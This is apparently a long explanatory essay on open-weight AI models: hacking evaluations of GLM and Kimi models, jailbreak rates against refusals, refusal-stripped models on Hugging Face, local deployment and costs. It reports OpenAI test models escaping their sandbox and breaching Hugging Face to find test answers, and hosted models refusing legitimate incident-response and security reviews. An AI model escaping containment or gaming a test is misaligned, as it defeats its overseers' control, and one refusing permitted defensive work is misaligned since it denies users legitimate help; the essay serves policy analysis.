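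The fourth step is the hardest to do in time. The best evidence about misuse comes from actual cases, which happen after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. Before a release, developers and governments have to rely on laboratory tests and on what happened with weaker models.

The US government took a similar approach in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency to which Meta had cited its use policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency considered the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, collect evidence about their risks, and decide in advance what evidence would call for action.

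This was sensible advice for the models of 2024, but monitoring cannot undo a release. If the government discovers that a published model is dangerous, it can only prepare for the consequences and try to influence the next release. The advice therefore works best when evaluators can detect a dangerous ability before a model's weights are published, either in closed models or in the developer's own tests.

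### Training gpt-oss to do harm

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations. As well as testing the model it planned to publish, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could. It described the results that August in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

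The researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and had it practise tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, it practised "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a specially prepared system to find hidden text.

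Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released and had rated below "High" in both subjects. "High" is the level of danger at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards. The retrained gpt-oss was slightly better than other developers' open-weight models at some biology tests, but it was not a substantial advance on them. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights.

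This test is better than the usual one, which measures a model with its refusals intact. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most attackers. But the result shows only what one team could do with mid-2025 methods. People can apply better training methods to the same weights later, and GLM-5.2 soon became an example.

### A baseline that rises with every release

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against models that were already available, which they call "a moving target". Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers consider a model safe to publish if it helps attackers at most 10% more than the best existing open model. After ten such releases, the newest model could help attackers about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as much as the first baseline.

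The objection applies only to OpenAI's comparison with other open models, which shifts as more models come out. Kapoor and colleagues had avoided this problem by asking, in the second step, about the risk without open models. OpenAI's definition of "High" for biology is unaffected because it measures how much a model helps a novice against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

Closed models complicate the choice of baseline. An open model can add to the danger even if a hosted model with the same test scores can already help write a cyberattack, because the host can refuse requests and ban customers.

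Özcan and colleagues also criticise the lack of outside oversight. OpenAI set its own thresholds and decided whether its model had passed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The three writers want shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, and the weights of some future models might go only to verified users.

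### How far open models trail on hacking

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders early warning and time to fix their systems, using the best closed models, before anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI calls this "preparation time". It measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for two models published in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for those published between January and September 2025.

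AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out how a program operates without its source code. The easiest tasks suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

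The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. They also have no security staff or defensive software, so a model can attack conspicuously without being caught.

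The open models were much cheaper. One long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone running the weights on rented chips might pay more or less.

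AISI warned that the estimate might not hold for the next generation. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, and no open model had yet matched them.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, now does much of the monitoring that NTIA recommended. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6.

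One of CAISI's main tests is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each bug, the model has to write an exploit, a program that uses the bug in an attack. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing V8 or reading off-limits memory. The hardest step is running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

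Whether GLM-5.2 refused a hacking request depended on whether the request sounded malicious. It declined most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers added well-known tricks for bypassing refusals. But CAISI also tested refusals with ten ExploitBench tasks that had no openly malicious purpose, and the model never declined to write an exploit for them. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. CAISI left the model's refusals in place throughout, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

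Moonshot opened its hosted version of Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In their joint assessment of 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 24% (slightly more than in CAISI's own report). On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5.

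Kimi K3 failed to use any of the 41 bugs to run code of its choice, while the most capable American models succeeded with 20 on average. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone gave it initial access to their networks.

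### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Meanwhile, subscribers could use the model on Z.ai's servers. The business news site KrASIA reported that the most sensitive security functions were limited to selected partners and verified users.

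Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model card reports that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", with the largest gains in exploiting bugs rather than finding them. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 exploitation tasks, it solved 130 within six hours, up from 39. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

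All of these gains came from further training of the base model Z.ai had used for GLM-5.2. The weights published in June were therefore already close to a much more dangerous model. An outsider would have needed training tasks like Z.ai's and a lot of computing power, so few could have done the same. Still, CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 measured only what the model could do as released, and two months later Z.ai had more than doubled the score. A worst-case test like OpenAI's might have given some warning.

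noze's *GLM-5.3*, an account of the release, dates publication of the weights to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline. The delay was then 11 days rather than two weeks.

Reports disagree about GLM-5.3's licence. GLM-5.2 came under the MIT licence, which lets people use a model for anything, and so did GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai published a day after GLM-5.3. That may be why some people attribute the MIT licence to GLM-5.3 as well. noze read the terms on Hugging Face on 2 September and describes them as almost identical to MIT's, except for a clause that applies above $10 billion. According to the cloud company Spheron, businesses that sell access to hosted models and have more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai to keep using GLM-5.3 commercially. The clause might make a very large host more careful, but it doesn't apply to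 a hacker who rents a few machines.

### Anthropic's 50 exploits

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. In these tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). If the two models were equally good and the attempts independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least six about half the time.

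In a second test, each model tried to take control of 100 open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded with 4% and Mythos Preview with 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time. Anthropic also had a researcher test GLM-5.3 on a copy of a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's developer.

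CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September, calling GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placing it about four months behind the best American models. The table compares the results that Vonk reports with those on Z.ai's model card.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits per attempt | Anthropic | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
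| ExploitBench, partial credit | Z.ai | 54.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5% |
| ExploitBench, partial credit, best of three attempts | CAISI | 61.1% | Best American result: 100% |
| ExploitGym | Z.ai, six-hour limit | 15.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.7% |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | Best American result: 44.4% |

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best models of September. GLM-5.3 can therefore be almost as good as Mythos Preview and still be well behind the September models. A gap of about four months fits both results.

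Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Some of these attacks require access to the weights or to parts of the model's input that Anthropic does not let customers control, so the comparison is partly between two ways of releasing a model. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, people had posted versions without its refusals.

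Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk, who usually recommends running models locally, notes that Anthropic's analysis ends with a call for governments to test later GLM models. He thinks the call could be sincere and still benefit the company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a similar interest when he warned in August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which made GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier than CAISI's choice of comparison did.

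Testers without this interest also found a large jump. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The testing company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen realistic multi-stage attacks to carry out. The model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

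Irregular found a reason to distrust some of the bug-finding scores. It had planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, which could help it notice what had changed. GLM-5.3's best result was 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that also measures how well a model finds known flaws in existing software, so memory may have helped there too. Once a bug has been found, building a working exploit for it depends less on noticing changes, and security researchers worry more about the exploitation scores.

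GLM-5.3 would count as a substantial addition even by the lenient method of comparing each new model with earlier open ones. Kimi K3 had never completed the hardest step in ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 had never taken control of a program in Anthropic's second test. But a higher test score shows only that attackers have a better tool, and the added damage also depends on what else an attack requires and how defenders respond.

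### Looking for real attacks

Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, argued on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the warnings went further than the evidence supported. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert considers this an argument against banning open models.

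The lack of any publicly known serious attack involving GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that none had happened. Only six weeks had passed, victims can take months to notice a break-in, and investigators can seldom tell from stolen data or damaged files which model the attacker used. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 has already enabled a serious attack and, if it has, a 20% chance that investigators would have publicly linked the attack to the model by now. Hearing of no such case should lower the first estimate only to about 44%.

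The public record of misuse also over-represents closed models. Anthropic was able to report that criminals and spies had used Claude for large parts of their attacks because the requests passed through its servers. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines leaves no such record with Z.ai, the model's developer.

The documented cases involving open-weight models are few and mostly modest. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malicious software in emails sent to government bodies and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The program, known as LAMEHUG, used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 Coder to write commands for collecting information and documents from the victim's computer. An experienced programmer could have written those commands in advance. The program also reached Qwen through Hugging Face's service, so a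 host could have cut off its access.

A second case turned out to be a false alarm. In August 2025, three weeks after gpt-oss came out, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that used the smaller gpt-oss model to write its attack code. Researchers at New York University had made the program, which ESET called PromptLock, to study whether such an attack was possible. It showed that the method could work, but no criminal had used it.

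A third report is harder to assess. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is software that lets a model carry out a series of actions. Open-source agent software can run with a closed model, so the report does not establish that the attackers used an open-weight model. The attack also came before GLM-5.3's weights were published.

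In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking much cheaper and easier to obtain. But people can already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes.

Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks most of the danger lies beyond software bugs. Criminal hacking also involves breaking into networks, staying hidden, moving between computers and collecting payment. No single task holds most criminals back, he argues, but a model run privately that helps with many of them could let one person supervise several attacks at once. If he is right, familiar kinds of attack would become more common, and investigators would struggle to trace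 the increase to any one model.

GLM-5.3's size still excludes some attackers. Its 753 billion weights take about 377 GB even at 4 bits each, so running it requires data-centre chips. An organised group can rent these easily, though renting leaves a payment record and gives the cloud company a chance to notice. GLM-5.3-Flash is less than half the size. In one of Anthropic's tests, it turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in an eight-hour run that needed 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

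### What a delay can buy

Developers have held back their strongest models in different ways.

| Release | Who had access first | Time until anyone could download the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | A few research partners | Nine months for the largest version |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected defenders, on hosted servers | Anthropic has not published them |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot's customers, on hosted servers | 11 days, as planned |
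| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Z.ai's customers and security partners | 11 days |

Z.ai's partners worked with GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. This avoided the weakness of LLaMA's approval process, which let any approved applicant leak the files. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no date for dropping the requirement.

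A delay gives defenders time to use the new model to find and fix bugs. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. But a fix protects a computer only once it is installed. If half of the computers still running a faulty program received the fix every 30 days, only 22% of all affected computers would have it after 11 days. About 96% would have it after four and a half months, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

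Mythos Preview gave defenders a more useful head start. Its users found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders without access had to wait for others to find the flaws in the software they relied on.

If the delay is long enough, outside evaluators can also use it to test the model. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after the release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 23 days after the weights were published. If Z.ai had waited a month, it could have read CAISI's results before deciding whether to publish the weights. AISI and CAISI finished their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 before the planned publication date, but Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Z.ai announced the length of its delay before the tests were over, which suggests that it never seriously considered keeping the weights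 private.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication. Any work on the model's refusals during the delay may have discouraged people who only write prompts, but could do little to stop someone who has the weights.

A writer at Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on protecting computer systems. Better protection is worthwhile regardless of what happens to open models, because attackers also use closed ones. But it takes time, which is a reason for developers to wait longer before releasing open models. Z.ai's 11-day wait added very little to the gap of about four months between the capabilities of closed and open models. If that gap continues to narrow, defenders will have less warning from closed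 models, and open developers would have to wait much longer than Z.ai did to make up for it.

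## 2025 and 2026: what users gain from local and offline models

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it gave up control over how people used the model. Many users run models locally mainly for that independence. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a security team can study an attack without a host's filter blocking the work.

### Patient records that stay in the hospital

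In *Who labels best?* (2026), Fink, Bischoff and colleagues at Heidelberg University Hospital tested whether language models could turn radiologists' reports into tables for research. They used 2,923 reports on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. Each model had to fill in 14 fields per report, such as whether there was a clot and whether the heart showed signs of strain. Eighteen open-weight models ran on a local workstation with a 48 GB graphics card, and four versions of GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's servers.

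The best local model, TII's Falcon3-10b, matched GPT-4.1-mini with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means finding every correct entry and adding no wrong ones. Eight radiologists doing the same job scored 0.92, and a program with fixed rules scored 0.81. The best method applied the rules first and used a model only for entries the rules could not handle. It filled in 99.8% of the fields correctly with a typical local model and 99.9% with a typical hosted one.

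The task was fairly easy because the models only had to copy information from finished reports that followed one template, not diagnose patients. The choice of model also mattered, since the smallest version of DeepSeek R1 scored only 0.65. The team used only de-identified reports, so the study compared accuracy but did not test how well local use protects real patient records.

Local models have done worse on other medical tasks. *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models* found that gpt-oss and Apertus trailed commercial models at answering patients' questions after orthopaedic surgery. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, open-weight models were worse than GPT-5.3 Chat at spotting when a radiology report rules something out. A hospital may therefore have to accept more mistakes in exchange for privacy.

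The university hospital in Magdeburg offers a local model to its staff for everyday work. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, report that 322 people had registered. The model, a 90-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, ran on a single data-centre chip. Of the 91 people who completed a survey, 40 said it saved them at least half an hour a week, while 12 complained of false answers, such as invented references. The time savings are the users' own estimates, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to respond.

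### A copy that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

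Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws.

The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported, and customers regained access the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the service returned with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique over 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. When the filter blocked a Fable 5 user's request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it.

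None of this can happen to a downloaded model, which stays the same until the user replaces the file. Even under a government order, the developer cannot switch off the copy, because it has no connection to it. This stability also helps anyone who has carefully tested a model for one job. The Heidelberg team used dated versions of GPT-4.1 so that the model would not change during the study, but OpenAI decides how long to keep offering them. The hospital can keep using Falcon3-10b for as long as it has a machine that runs it.

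A local copy of an open-weight model would have been only a partial substitute for Fable 5, because the open-weight models of the time were closer to Opus 4.8 than to Fable 5. Customers could already switch to Opus 4.8 immediately, since Anthropic's other models stayed online. A copy that is never updated also keeps its faults, and its knowledge goes out of date.

Having a local copy also doesn't exempt its owner from the law. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Existing copies would still work under such a ban, but a company that wanted to comply might have to stop using them.

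### Hugging Face investigates a break-in

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The agent then stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the hosts' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own infrastructure and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face did not name the models that had failed,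 but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with refusals reduced and its usual filters turned off. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

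Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigns for open models, had a similar problem with less at stake. He writes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to complete a security review of his team's own software. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 completed it.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Nobody has published a comparison of GLM-5.2's analysis with what a closed model could have done without the filter. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A host can solve the problem by vetting defenders, and OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, but vetting takes time that a company under attack may not have. Hugging Face and *SEC536*, from the security training organisation SANS, advise companies to have a tested open-weight model ready before an incident, along with the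 hardware to run it if the model is as large as GLM-5.2.

### Working without a connection

Once the weights are on a computer, the model needs no internet connection, so a rural clinic or a ship can use it. A 6 GB model, small enough for an ordinary laptop, takes about 13 hours to download over a slow connection of one megabit per second. If the connection is too poor to download it, someone can bring the file on a memory stick.

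Other organisations have an internet connection but do not allow confidential data to leave their network. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* notes that Japanese hospitals have put models on internal servers to help write medical documents. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* describes running some models on a system with no internet access, whereas using GPT-4o or Gemini meant anonymising the cases and sending them out.

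An offline model can search only documents that someone has stored locally. The models that fit on a laptop are among the weakest, and a remote clinic may have nobody else to check their answers. Disconnecting a machine from the internet makes it harder to attack, but someone then has to bring in software updates by hand.

### Specialist jobs, small languages and research

Adapting a small model to a single job can be very cheap. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026), researchers trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen 3 to follow set procedures in conversations with customers. Generating the examples cost about $40 and the fine-tuning $10 to $40. Compared with giving a leading closed model the whole procedure in every prompt, the savings covered the training cost within 500 conversations. The small model cost about one 65th as much per token as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and would cost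 closer to one 40th as much as Sonnet 5.5 at October 2026 prices. This approach is less flexible, since a change in procedure may require new training.

Speakers of small languages can use the same freedom. Magdeburg's Llama model supports eight languages, all widely spoken, and handles questions about images only in English. Someone who needs Welsh can train the published weights on Welsh text even if Meta never adds the language. Adding a language is harder than teaching a procedure because, as with Alpaca and Guanaco, fine-tuning changes how a model answers much more than it adds knowledge. A small language also may not have enough digital text to teach the model what it lacks.

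Researchers can also use published weights to study what happens inside a model, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2-Chat's refusals. Outsiders cannot do this with the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI deactivated it and arranged for METR and Redwood Research to assess its behaviour on agreed terms. A prototype like this may behave in ways that no open-weight model yet does, so researchers who rely on published weights may be late to study some dangers.

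### When owning the hardware pays

Owning hardware costs roughly the same each month however much someone uses it, while a hosted service charges for each token. Owning is cheaper above this volume:

break-even tokens per month = monthly cost of owning ÷ price per token

In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) put the cost of two data-centre chips for gpt-oss-120b at $30,000. Spread over three years, that is $833 a month, and electricity during working hours adds $21, for a total of $854. They estimate that the machine can handle 139 million tokens a month during those hours.

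The table compares this with hosted prices that *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) collected in October 2026. The comparison assumes, as Pan and colleagues do, that a third of the tokens are input tokens and two thirds are the more expensive output tokens.

| Hosted model | Average price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Share of the machine's capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
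| Claude Opus 5.5 | $14.67 | 58 million | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $7.33 | 117 million | 84% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.38 | 2.2 billion | 1,600% |

The expensive models are over a year newer than gpt-oss-120b and much stronger, so although owning a machine looks affordable next to them, a hosted open-weight model is a fairer comparison. To beat the hosted model on cost, the machine would have to do 16 times as much work as it can. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar result for a rented chip, which would need to handle about 13 times its measured capacity to beat a service that charges $0.60 per million tokens.

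The calculation also excludes staff costs. If maintaining the machine took $2,000 of staff time each month, even the break-even volume against Opus 5.5 would rise to 195 million tokens, more than the machine can handle.

Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about small models, which they expect to pay for themselves within three months on a $2,000 gaming card. That estimate depends on the card being busy throughout the working day, but they recommend small models to businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month. At the prices they used, 10 million tokens from GPT-5 would have cost about $71, so the card would take more than two years to pay off.

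Idle time is the main cost problem. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured the cost of running Mistral's Mixtral on two rented chips at $15.25 per million output tokens with one request a second, but $0.87 with 25 requests a second, because the chips can process many requests at once. The Magdeburg hospital estimated that its model cost about €150 per million tokens, compared with €10 to €15 for a hosted one. That estimate assumes only 25 tokens a second, which is probably the speed for one user at a time, so heavier use might lower the cost a lot.

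Very large users can save money. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a company would spend $200,000 a year running a busy conversational assistant on its own hardware and $6 million running it through a closed model's paid service, before staff costs.

The price per token can also be misleading, because some models write much more than others. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B with long reasoning wrote about ten times as many tokens per task as GPT-6.1 Sol. Qwen's tokens were cheaper, but each of its runs cost $0.83 at hosted prices, compared with $0.61 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

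Saving money is a weak reason for most hospitals and small companies to buy hardware. Grünig and colleagues expect their local system to remain more expensive than a hosted service, but think control over sensitive data is worth the extra cost. They suggest that renting private machines from a European cloud company might be a cheaper compromise.

### What the user takes on

Someone who runs a model locally has to do the work that a host would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) lists controlling access, keeping logs, monitoring use, testing for weaknesses and enforcing rules. A hospital must also secure the server, because records kept on site can still be stolen. The agent got into Hugging Face's systems even though Hugging Face has far more technical staff than most hospitals.

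Users also have to handle updates themselves. If the developer publishes a better model, the hospital has to notice it, test it on its own work and install it. The software that runs the model needs security fixes as well. Magdeburg's cost estimate leaves out maintenance, upgrades and security patches.

The user also decides which filters to run and has to deal with the filters' mistakes. A school needs a filter on its pupils' chatbot. A security team analysing malicious code may want no filter, but it should then limit who can use the model.

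A criminal who downloads the same model can ignore all of these duties. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. Running a local model lets a hospital keep its records out of any such store, but it also lets a criminal avoid the investigation.

The June order worked within hours because Fable 5 ran only on servers where Anthropic could have it switched off. If the weights had been public, foreign users would have kept their copies. That would have protected them if the order was a mistake, but the government would have had no way to enforce it if the danger was real.

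The same applies to GLM-5.2, which accepted attack commands from Hugging Face's investigators and would accept them from an attacker. A host can vet its customers to try to tell defenders from attackers, but the defenders then depend on the host's approval again.

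## 2026: what can still be enforced after the download

Nobody can switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 on a private machine. But most people download models from a few websites, and running a very large one usually requires rented hardware. The companies that run those sites or rent out the hardware can refuse service. Governments can regulate these companies, developers, and businesses that use the models.

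### Hosting sites

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), which announced the chip maker's agreement to buy the site for $12.9 billion. The site's content policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Before uploading a model, users must also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove models and close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

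A model that no longer refuses requests does not clearly break these rules, because whoever modified it may not have designed it for attacks. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). One popular method edits the weights to suppress refusals. The public radio station WYSU (2026) put the number of models made this way at over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

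Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, had earlier counted more modified-model repositories, 8,608, but searched for more terms, including "unlock" and "role-play", so the difference doesn't mean that the number has since fallen. Many repositories also duplicate a model from another repository in a different file format, so there are fewer distinct models than repositories. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

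In early October Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another modified version from the same uploader, which users can download after accepting some conditions, and a third from a different uploader, whose description says it was "built for offensive cybersecurity". The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only one. If the advertising was the reason, other uploaders can avoid removal by describing their models more mildly.

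Some harmful models are hard to find. Protect AI, a Hugging Face partner, scans files for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. But checking whether a model still refuses dangerous requests requires running it, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has the infrastructure to test thousands of models efficiently. In 2025 Hugging Face asked people to report violations, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Anyone can find models with telltale tags by searching, so the difficulty of detection does not explain why those models stay up.

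Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of downloads, so removing their models would probably affect casual users. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution creates risks of its own.

People can also move a banned model to another site. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Its users organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. In November 2026 Hugging Face disabled five repositories after a security firm found a Windows trojan in two of them and hidden instructions to AI agents in the other three. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*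 (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an identical copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another download site. As with Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA, the removals did not affect copies that people already had.

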